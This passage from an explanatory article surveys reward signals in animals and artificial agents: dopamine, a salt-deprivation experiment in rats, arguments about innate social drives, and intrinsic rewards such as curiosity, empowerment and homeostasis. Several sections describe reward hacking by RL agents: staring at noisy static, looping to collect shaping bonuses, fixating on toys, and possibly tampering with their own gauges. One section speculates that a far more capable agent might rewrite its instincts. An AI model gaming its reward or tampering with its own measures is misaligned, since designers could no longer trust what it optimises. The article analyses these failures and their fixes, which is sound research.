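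Others dispute what the dopamine signal is for. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the literature and added a new study of which aspects of reward survive dopamine depletion. They concluded that dopamine is responsible neither for the pleasure of a reward nor for learning about it, and proposed that it controls "incentive salience", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on the animal. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, treat liking, wanting and learning as three separable processes. Schultz restated the original interpretation in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015). The monkey recordings are consistent with both interpretations, because a burst at the light could train a prediction, draw the monkey to the lever, or do both. Schultz and colleagues had themselves suggested that the signal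 influences choices as well as learning.

The reward term r also depends on the body's state. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted a salty solution, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below baseline. After sodium depletion, the same neurons' activity peaked higher for salt than for sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) explains such results using a simulation with a homeostatic reward, which is positive when salt brings the body closer to its ideal sodium level. Once the simulated rat passes that level, more salt produces a negative prediction error.

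The prediction-error account can explain this as long as the animal tastes the salt. It has more trouble explaining why an animal would want salt before it has learned that salt can be pleasant.

### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘Wanting’*, tested this in 12 female rats. Because rats will not usually choose to drink very strong salt solution, they fitted each rat with a tube that delivered liquid into its mouth. A metal lever slid into the cage with a distinctive sound before each infusion of 9 per cent salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar solution, and a third lever was not followed by any infusion. The rats received the infusions whatever they did.

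The rats quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected them with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, two drugs that mimic the brain signals of severe salt deficiency. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day the experimenters presented the levers without any infusions, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good.

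When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached it at once and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. One rat went to the spot before the lever came out. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or fonder of levers in general. More than 80 per cent of the rats also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make in response to pleasant tastes.

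The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day. They showed 40 times as many positive reactions to it as on any previous day, and less than half as much disgust. But tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. In a separate check that night, they voluntarily drank an average of 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. After the rats had had free access to salt for five days, the experimenters tested the levers alone again. The salt lever had lost much of its attraction, and the rats partly avoided it again, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the day of the deficiency test.

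Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons produce after intense activity. In rats that were short of salt and saw the salt lever, Fos in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, was 1,700 per cent higher than in normal rats. In the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons, it was more than 450 per cent higher. Salt deficiency without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The groups were small, and Fos can only identify which regions were active, not how the brain computes the lever's new value.

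### Why a stored value is not enough

A critic that stores one number for each cue would have failed this test. By the end of training, its number for the salt lever would be strongly negative. The injections changed the rat's body but gave the critic no new data to learn from. The number could rise only gradually, after the rat had tasted salt in its new state. Adding the sodium level to the critic's inputs would not reliably help, because its training included no low levels and so no evidence that the sign would reverse.

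The rats must have remembered what the lever predicted, which was an intense salty taste, and evaluated that taste according to their current need:

value of cue = fixed rule(predicted taste, present need)

The rats learned the prediction, since rats aren't born knowing what a metal lever means. They had never had a chance to learn that salt is good when sodium is low, so that rule is probably innate.

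The household robot could face a similar test. Suppose its designer adds a penalty for overcharging, and its owners always keep it fully charged. A charging cable in the garage overcharges it, so it learns to avoid the garage. One day its battery runs low for the first time. If the robot has stored only a bad value for the garage, it will stay away, but if it has stored the fact that the garage supplies current and applies its drives to that prediction, it will go straight there. LeCun's planner can do this because it computes the intrinsic cost of predicted states, though the critic module in his design cannot, because it is trained on past costs. Byrnes's model can also produce the result if one assessor predicts the taste of salt and the steering subsystem combines that prediction with the body's sodium level.

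Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). In simplified form, it adds log κ (kappa) to the cue's learned value, where κ reflects the current state of the brain and body. During training κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If that value is −2 and salt deficiency raises log κ to 5, the cue's value rises at once to +3. But if log κ applied to every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would also have become attractive. The formula therefore works only if the animal also remembers which taste each lever predicts, and Robinson and Berridge accept that a sensory memory of saltiness is necessary.

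Animals do not always recompute values in this way. In earlier experiments, rats that had to choose an action to obtain salt did not do so until they had tasted salt again while deficient. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue such as the lever makes the difference. Zhang and colleagues cite older studies that support this, in which rats sought out a sour or bitter flavour they had once tasted mixed with salt, before tasting any salt while deficient. So a rat seems to have at least two ways of valuing things, one that responds immediately to a new need and one that relies on remembered experience. Salt may also be a favourable case, since wild animals often run short of it and natural selection would have favoured a built-in rule for seeking it. Wants without such an evolutionary history might change much more slowly.

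### Human kindness as an existence proof

Most people care to some degree about what happens to others. If all motivation ultimately comes from built-in reward, then at least one set of built-in signals, combined with a learning algorithm and a human life, produces an agent that cares. This shows that such an agent is possible, but not how to build one. The *Asterisk* essay expresses the hope that neuroscience could show how to do this in AI. According to the essay, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has become more optimistic because maternal instinct allows a baby to control a far more capable adult.

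The proof works only if the concern comes from the reward function, and Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that it does. If MuZero, a program that learns to plan, received a reward of zero for everything, it would act at random forever and never "start fighting for justice". In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and sociality, just as others control aggression, and Byrnes expects the same in humans. He also appeals to David Hume's principle that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be done. On this view, a cortex that only learned to predict its sensory input would have no preferences.

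The MuZero example shows that a learning agent needs some reward, but not that it needs a social one. A child whose only rewards were food and warmth might still learn to please the adults who provided them. But this kindness would be a secondary reward, and should fade once it no longer brought food or warmth. The rodent evidence is more direct, but its relevance to concern for others varies. For example, Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified hypothalamic neurons that make isolation unpleasant for mice and drive them to seek company, but a mouse could want company without minding whether its companion was in pain.

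Human variation complicates the argument further. Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths who understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it but are not motivated by it. They support his claim that kindness needs its own drives, since intelligence alone does not produce it, but they also show that the human design does not produce it reliably. He adds that autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and few negative social emotions, all have atypical social instincts. SM fits his theory poorly, because he assigns the amygdala to the learning subsystem. Her case suggests that social feelings depend on learned circuits as well as innate rules, and that damage to either could presumably remove them.

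Upbringing might account for some of this variation. Byrnes thinks its influence on adults is limited, because people keep learning after they leave home and settle into habits that suit their innate disposition and the world they live in. He cites parents whose grown children abandon the behaviour they were taught, which is a familiar pattern but not a measurement. Even if he is right about childhood, adults still live among people who reward kindness and punish cruelty. The existence proof therefore does not establish that human drives would produce concern for others in an agent that grew up without human company.

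No one has written down the brain's built-in drives. Byrnes says researchers do not yet know how the brain implements altruism or sympathy, and that the circuitry could turn out to be "a frightfully complicated mess". He has proposed artificial reward functions to try to fill this gap.

It is also unclear whether kindness would survive a large increase in capability. People mostly live among others of similar ability who can resist or punish them, so it is hard to know how much of their good behaviour depends on the threat of resistance or punishment. A mother is much more capable than her baby and usually still cares for it, but she cannot redesign her own instincts, and a much more capable agent might be able to. The *Asterisk* essay itself warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers people might not carry over to superintelligence.

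### How much of the cortex starts from scratch?

Byrnes's division of the brain is controversial. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), he presents the figure of more than 90 per cent as a hypothesis. In his view, the cortex's learning rules and broad architecture are innate, and only the content it learns comes from experience.

Byrnes surveys opinion on whether the cortex learns from scratch, in what he calls a "caricatured" summary. He says that the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly explicitly supports the idea, and that Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both work on brain-inspired AI, probably would too. He lists as opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who believe that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of a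 neural network, and think a newborn's cortex already contains useful skills.

The evidence is consistent with both views. Newborns' special attention to faces might reflect innate knowledge in the cortex, but Byrnes attributes it to a brainstem mechanism that directs their gaze while the cortex learns. He also notes that the telencephalon, largely the cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. This suggests that flexible behaviour requires a large learning subsystem, but the figures would also fit a large cortex full of innate modules.

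A computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), described in the *Asterisk* essay, learns to judge where a person is looking from a few simple innate cues. It starts with a detector for objects that set other objects in motion, and uses it to learn what hands look like. With the help of a face detector, it then learns to detect the direction of gaze, on the assumption that people tend to look towards hands. The model shows that a learner could acquire an important social skill without an innate concept of attention, but not that babies actually acquire it that way.

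Whether the cortex learns from scratch matters to anyone who hopes to copy human kindness into an artificial agent. If it does, the innate basis of concern for others lies mostly in the steering subsystem, and an engineer who worked out that subsystem's rules could in principle attach them to a different learning algorithm. But if the cortex already contains concepts such as "friend" or "cheat" at birth, the rules may depend on those concepts, and the same reward function attached to a randomly initialised network might produce an agent with quite different concerns.

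## Which signals have designers built in, and what did the agents do?

Nobody has written down the brain's drives, so designers of artificial agents have had to create their own. They usually write them by hand, but occasionally they use a search program to find them. Most hand-written signals fall into four families. Curiosity rewards an agent for finding things it cannot yet predict or has rarely seen. Empowerment rewards it for having control over what happens next. Homeostatic drives reward it for keeping internal variables such as energy near their ideal levels, and social drives reward it for interacting with another agent.

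### Curiosity as prediction error

The oldest curiosity reward is the error in the agent's own forecast. If f is the agent's world model, x is the present observation and a is the action, the reward is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the next observation x′:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here φ (phi) compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, as LeCun's JEPA models do. The reward falls as a place becomes familiar, so the agent has to go elsewhere to get more reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work and its revival to Pathak and colleagues in 2017.

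In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the game score only for evaluation. They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it can reveal the task. In some games, for example, a reward of +1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score.

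The agents nevertheless learned to play many of the games. The researchers tried several versions of φ. The curious agent outscored one that acted at random in 75 per cent of the Atari games when φ came from a network trained to guess which action connected two successive observations, and in 70 per cent when φ was an untrained random network. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

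Breakout illustrates why curiosity can earn points. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick removed leaves a less familiar pattern. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, so it learns to keep the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because game designers make new things appear as the player progresses. When exploring has little to do with scoring, a curious agent can do worse than a random one. The results therefore depend partly on how games are designed, and houses are not designed so that opening every cupboard helps the household robot with the laundry.

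### The noisy TV

Suppose the house contains a television showing static. No model can predict the next frame, so the prediction error never falls, and the robot can collect reward indefinitely by watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Burda and colleagues tested agents in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the farthest one. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the reward consistently in longer runs.

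The randomness can come from the agent's controls instead of a screen. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested a prediction-error bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare and hard to reach. Their version sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random. The agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms because, near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. It averaged 400 points, while the same learning algorithm without the bonus averaged 2,497.

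*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes watching TV static as reward hacking, meaning that the agent maximises its specified reward without gathering useful information. It describes an alternative that rewards the agent for increases in prediction error and penalises it for decreases. The agent would gain reward by turning towards the static and lose it by turning away, so it would gain nothing by continuing to watch.

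Another remedy is to choose φ so that it represents only what the agent can affect. Static that doesn't depend on the robot's actions then drops out of the reward. This is less reliable than Belikov suggests by counting it among the easy workarounds. The television in the 2018 maze responded to the agent's actions, and it also slowed the agent that used such a φ. A robot with a remote control would have the same problem.

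### Visit counts and random network distillation

A designer can avoid prediction altogether and reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. If n(s) is the number of visits to state s, two common rewards are

r = 1/n(s) and r = 1/√n(s)

On the fourth visit to the kitchen, the robot would receive 0.25 under the first formula and 0.5 under the second. Counting works well on a small grid, but a camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice, so nearly every state would count as new. Researchers have therefore used pseudo-counts, which treat similar states as partly familiar.

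Burda and colleagues measured familiarity in another way, with two neural networks that receive the current observation. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output, and the reward is its remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output has no useful meaning, but a large error in predicting it indicates an unfamiliar observation, because neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. The same observation always produces the same target output, so the predictor does not have to predict a random event.

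With this bonus added to the game score, the agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 3,700 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. The method did less well on two other games that require exploration. It found no positive rewards on Pitfall! and averaged 8,666 points on Private Eye, where the human average was 69,571.

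The researchers called the agent's most characteristic failure "dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected the points it could reliably obtain, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them. A household robot with this drive might similarly linger in dangerous places, such as the top of the stairs.

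The bonus also did little for long-term planning. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the last room by leaving two easily found doors closed. Opening a nearby door brings an immediate reward, and the agent rarely discovered the benefit of saving keys.

### Learning progress

Static is surprising but teaches the agent nothing. Schmidhuber's second proposal of 1991 was therefore to reward improvement in the model. If e is the prediction error on one observation, measured before and after the model learns from it, the reward is

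r = e(before) − e(after)

With made-up errors for the household robot, the two curiosity rewards rank its options differently:

| What the robot observes | Error before | Error after | Prediction-error reward | Learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| New room | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Static | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The robot watches the static under the first reward and explores the new room under the second. In practice, improvement is hard to measure from a single observation. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several curiosity rewards on a 30-by-30 grid whose cells each displayed a pattern of 200 binary pixels. Cells in the left half always displayed the same pattern, and cells in the right half displayed a new random one at every visit. They ran each method five times and, after 35,000 steps, measured the world model's average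 error on the left half, where learning was possible.

| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Learning progress over one step | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Current error minus a learned estimate of the unavoidable error | 1.86 |
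| Current error minus the true unavoidable error | 1.74 |

Random movement is a strong baseline here because the grid has no obstacles and a wandering agent easily reaches the learnable half. Still, four of the curiosity rewards produced worse models than no reward. Random network distillation does not require predicting random events, but it failed when it received the pixels because each freshly generated pattern was still new.

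Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result for learning progress to the noise in a single observation. Another likely cause is that a training step on a random pattern moves the prediction slightly closer to that same pattern, so the measured error falls even though the model has learned nothing useful.

One method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain in each grid cell after learning, and subtracts that estimate from the current error. The network is called a critic, although it predicts leftover error rather than future reward. Its estimates for the random cells came within 5 per cent of the correct value by step 400, long before the world model had finished learning. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 70.9 per cent of its time in the learnable half of the grid, compared with 42.6 per cent for random movement. The method has not been tested outside this small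 grid, or compared with approaches that use disagreement among several world models as the reward.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's capacity to influence what it will later observe. Belikov uses the definition that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is the action, S′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state s. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2. The mutual information, I, is high when many next states are possible but each action has a predictable result.

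Suppose the household robot can move one square in any of four directions. Its empowerment depends on where it stands:

- In the middle of an open floor, the four actions lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.
- In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave it in place. There are three possible outcomes, and if the robot makes them equally likely, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.
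- On a slippery open floor where half of its moves go in a random direction, the next square is still uncertain by 2 bits overall, but knowing the action leaves about 1.55 bits of uncertainty. Its empowerment is only 0.45 bits.

A robot rewarded for empowerment would therefore avoid corners and slippery floors. It would also ignore static that it cannot influence, because the randomness adds equally to both entropy terms and cancels out. But a remote control that reliably selected among 100 channels would provide log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the robot would earn more reward by pressing buttons than by moving around the house. Belikov calls this failure "camping on a toy" and compares it with compulsive gaming.

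Computing the maximum exactly is usually impractical. One approximation trains a network q to guess which action caused a transition, and rewards the agent with

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. On the open floor, if the robot chooses each direction equally often, q can identify the action with certainty and the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. With continuous actions, the agent can inflate this reward by making ever larger movements, so the designer has to limit their range.

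Measuring empowerment only one step ahead can also miss real control. For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons on each of two steps, and a light then comes on only if the presses were different. If the agent presses at random, an observer who sees only one press learns nothing about the light, so each press has an empowerment of 0. Together, the two presses determine the light and provide 1 bit. Measuring empowerment over longer sequences solves this problem, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. Belikov derives these cases on paper and reports no experiments.

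### Homeostatic drives

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by its effect on the body. They represent the body's state as a list of variables h, such as glucose and temperature, each with an ideal value h*, its set point. The total deviation from the set points is

D(h) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

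and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that deviation:

r = D(h_t) − D(h_t₊₁)

D, called "the drive", combines all the animal's needs in one number. The exponents n and m determine how the needs combine, and setting both to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose the robot's charge is 3 units too low and its motor is 4 units too hot. Its total deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Three possible actions have the following rewards:

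| Action | Remaining deviations (charge, heat) | New D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge by 3 units | 0, 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cool by 3 units | 3, 1 | 3.16 | 1.84 |
| Charge by 3 units but heat the motor by 1 | 0, 5 | 5 | 0 |

Cooling gives more reward than charging because the robot is further from its ideal temperature than from its ideal charge. If the motor were already at the right temperature, the same charge would give a reward of 3 instead of 1. Keramati and Gutkin use this property to explain why one need can make satisfying another less rewarding. They choose n > m > 1 so that food is also more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, reducing a single deficit from 3 units to 2 gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, while reducing it from 2 to 1 gives 3.

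Their main theoretical result is that maximising discounted reward is equivalent to minimising discounted deviation from the set points. They prove it in continuous time, but the reason is easier to see in separate steps. Adding up the discounted rewards and collecting the terms for each D gives

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting deviation, D₀, so it can raise G only by lowering later deviations. A designer could get the same best policy by giving the agent a reward of −D at every step.

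The equivalence requires the discount factor γ to be less than 1. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the starting deviation minus the final one, whatever happened in between. A robot whose deviation went straight from 5 to 0 would receive a total of 5, and so would one whose deviation first rose to 9, stayed there for a step and then fell to 0. With γ = 0.9, the first robot still receives 5, but the second receives −4 + 0 + 0.81 × 9 = 3.29. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

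They also simulated an experiment in which animals received a cue before each injection of alcohol. The alcohol lowered the animals' body temperature on the first day, but this effect faded away over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agents could respond to the cue by warming up or doing nothing. On average, the 500 agents increasingly chose to warm up, because this kept their temperature closer to normal afterwards. More recently, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extended the approach to eating behaviour over longer periods.

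The equivalence describes the best possible policy but does not guarantee that an agent will learn it. It also assumes that the agent measures its needs correctly. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate the benefit of food from its taste and smell, and that very palatable food can cause overeating by making the estimate too high. An artificial agent could make similar errors, or tamper with its own gauge. Even with accurate measurements, an agent with every need at its set point can only lose reward, so it has no reason to leave the dock unless it can foresee a future need.

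### Social drives

Other agents are hard to predict, so curiosity might give rise to a drive to interact with them. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) tested this in *Wanting to be Understood* with two simulated agents on a small circle. On each step, an agent could move left, move right or stay still. It received the same buzz whether it crossed the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that followed the other agent at a constant distance. Both agents received the buzz only when they met directly, so to recognise the other agent, an agent had to detect that something was responding to it.

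The curiosity reward depended on a network that predicted whether the next step would bring a buzz, with confidence p:

r = 1 − p if the prediction was right

r = pⁿ if the prediction was wrong

With n = 2, an error with 90 per cent confidence earned a reward of 0.81, and a correct prediction with the same confidence earned 0.1. Once the network was fairly accurate, the reward favoured situations that looked predictable but could still surprise it. Over five runs, the agents developed no overall preference for each other. Fernando and colleagues explain that any predictor has weaknesses, so an agent can find surprises by interacting with a simple object.

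They then tried rewards that depend on reciprocity. The first paid an agent when a pattern of buzzes it had produced by moving recurred while it stayed still, as it would if the other agent had copied it. It also paid the agent for copying a pattern it had felt while still. A more general version replaced exact imitation with mutual information:

r = ΔI(my actions; what I feel next) + ΔI(what I feel; my next actions)

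The first term rewards influencing the other agent, and the second rewards being influenced by it. ΔI is the recent change in mutual information, calculated by comparing the last 20 short stretches of interaction with the oldest 15 of those 20. The first term resembles empowerment, but it counts only buzzes and rewards an increase in influence.

With either reward, the agents crossed each other much more often than they crossed the object or the shadow. They also did so when the researchers delayed the agents' actions by two steps, which forced them to anticipate each other. Removing the reward for being influenced did not reduce their contact, apparently because an agent that approached the other to influence it also came within the other's reach.

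In a second task, agent 0 received a private signal and earned points only when agent 1 was in the half of the circle that the signal indicated. Agent 1 earned nothing for its position and did not cooperate without the social rewards. When the agents had these rewards, agent 0 learned to guide agent 1 to the correct half by offering it rewarding interactions. Guiding it was harder without the reward for being influenced.

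Agent 1 helped because agent 0 had learned to exploit its drive for interaction, so the result isn't evidence of concern for others. Agent 1 would presumably have followed the same guidance to a place that was bad for it. The experiment was also narrow, since the two agents learned only about each other, the researchers chose by hand which events counted as influence, and both agents had matching drives. It is still unknown whether such an agent would seek out a person, or a partner with different drives.

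### Combining drives

These signals fail in different ways, so a designer might hope that one would correct another. Static, for example, produces high prediction error but offers little empowerment, while an agent with a familiar remote control has high empowerment and almost no prediction error. Belikov develops this idea in a research agenda published in September 2026.

In one of his examples, an agent learns distinct skills by making each skill recognisable from the states the agent visits. Starting at the centre of a circle, the agent could assign each skill a different direction and take only a tiny step each time. The skills would be easy to tell apart, but the agent would never explore the rest of the circle. An additional reward for novelty would push it outwards.

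Belikov also proposes making energy part of the agent's world. Each action would use energy, and a shortage would make movements weaker and less accurate. In his formula, the random error in movement grows with −ln(e/e_max), up to a fixed maximum, where e is the agent's energy and e_max is its full energy. The logarithmic term is 0 at full energy, about 0.7 at half and about 2.3 at one tenth. As on the slippery floor, less accurate movement reduces empowerment, so an agent rewarded for empowerment would have a reason to find food even without a separate hunger drive.

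This might interrupt an agent's fixation on a toy without ending it. A household robot could watch television until its battery ran low, recharge, and then resume watching. Belikov hopes that other agents would disrupt this habit by competing for resources or making the toy less predictable. But he notes that the agents might instead divide the toys among themselves, or exchange meaningless messages because each could reliably control the other's replies.

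He plans to test these possibilities in a simulated world of predators and prey that also contains a controllable toy and a noisy TV. The measurements would include the predators' average energy, how much of the world they explore and how long they spend on toys.

The existing experiments mostly combine a built-in drive with a reward for a particular task, as in the nine-room maze and the guidance task. In Burda and colleagues' preliminary tests, adding a small curiosity bonus to the score improved performance in four of five Atari games with rare rewards. But combining even two signals can require care. In the distillation experiments, Burda and colleagues used separate critics for the score and the novelty bonus so that each could have its own discount factor. Raising the score's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but then raising the bonus's discount factor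 by the same amount reduced it.

Combined signals can also share a weakness. Belikov suggests supplementing prediction error with information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. Static would then earn little, because it tells the agent nothing about the rest of the world. But if that state includes which face of a die is up, every throw provides log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of new information, so the agent could keep earning both rewards by throwing the die indefinitely. Belikov accepts that agents can exhaust or exploit any fixed set of intrinsic objectives, and thinks continued development would also require a growing supply of new challenges.

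## Should the built-in signal equal the designer's goal, and can a search find it?

Rewarding an agent only for what its designer wants it to achieve, without built-in drives such as curiosity or hunger, can work badly. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed that some simulated agents did better by the designer's own measure when they also received rewards for something else.

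### The optimal-reward problem

Singh and his co-authors separate two functions that designers often treat as one. The fitness function scores an agent's whole life by the designer's objective. The reward function provides the numbers from which the agent learns. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average:

r* = arg max E[fitness(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from the reward function r in an environment drawn at random from those it might face, and "arg max" means the r that makes the average largest. The term "fitness" comes from evolution, but any score can be used. For the household robot, it might be the number of items put away during its first year in a typical house.

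Under this definition, the designer searches for a reward function that helps agents succeed in many environments, and within that search each agent searches for a good policy in its own environment. In a longer paper with Jonathan Sorg, Singh and colleagues note that the optimal reward can never do worse than the designer's objective used directly as a reward, because that objective is one of the candidates. Whether it can do better depends on the agent.

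### Hunger and thirst in a gridworld

Their first test used a 6-by-6 grid, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner contained food and another contained water. These locations differed between environments but stayed the same throughout an agent's life. Eating relieved hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to the agent's fitness. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 on each step.

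The agents lived for 75,000 steps and used Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates a value for each action in each state. Their reward depended only on whether they were hungry and whether they were thirsty. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, and this one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

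A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 reward per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst does not appear in the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. Fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04, and some reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the agents did not eat often enough.

An agent rewarded only for eating can still learn to drink, but it takes many updates for the value of food to spread back to water. A thirst penalty gives the agent feedback sooner. Because water is useful in every environment, the search can build its usefulness into the reward, but each agent has to learn where the water is.

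The small penalties for hunger probably also helped by encouraging exploration. The agent's value estimates start near 0, so an action that has led to a penalty soon looks worse than one the agent has not tried. A reward that was positive for eating and 0 for everything else did not have this effect, and it did very poorly.

With unlimited time in an unchanging environment, Q-learning would also find the best policy from a fitness-based reward. The other rewards help because real learners are limited. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a review of work on exploration and curiosity, discusses the optimal-reward problem under bounded rationality, the study of how to decide well with limited resources.

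### Which bonuses are harmless?

Few designers can test thousands of reward functions, so they usually guess which bonuses will help. A bad guess can change what the agent learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for making progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

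The household robot could have the same problem. Suppose it is one square from its dock, and docking gives a reward of 2 and ends the task. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the dock, with no penalty for stepping away. With γ = 0.9, docking at once earns 2 + 1 = 3. Stepping away and back forever earns 0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 + …, or about 4.74, so the best policy is never to dock.

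Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and Φ (phi), called the potential, can be any function of the state. (In the previous section, φ stood for a compressed image.) For the robot, Φ is minus the number of squares to the dock, so it rises to 0 when the robot arrives.

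| Step | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| One square away → dock | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| One square away → two | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 |
| Two squares away → one | 1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |

Docking at once still earns 2 + 1 = 3. Going back and forth forever now earns −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 − …, which adds up to exactly 1, so docking is better. The bonus is worth 1 in total whichever the robot does. To see why, write out the discounted sum from a starting state s₀:

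[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

In the discounted sum of bonuses, the terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions cannot change its starting state, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not change how the policies rank. If the task can end, the potential has to be 0 at the end.

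Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is safe too. Ng and colleagues proved that any other change can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The standard mathematical model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that even with certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment responds to actions, no other additive bonus is safe.

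The homeostatic reward described earlier nearly has this form. If Φ is minus the agent's deviation from its set points, the reward lacks only the factor γ, and it can affect which policy is best only because that factor is missing.

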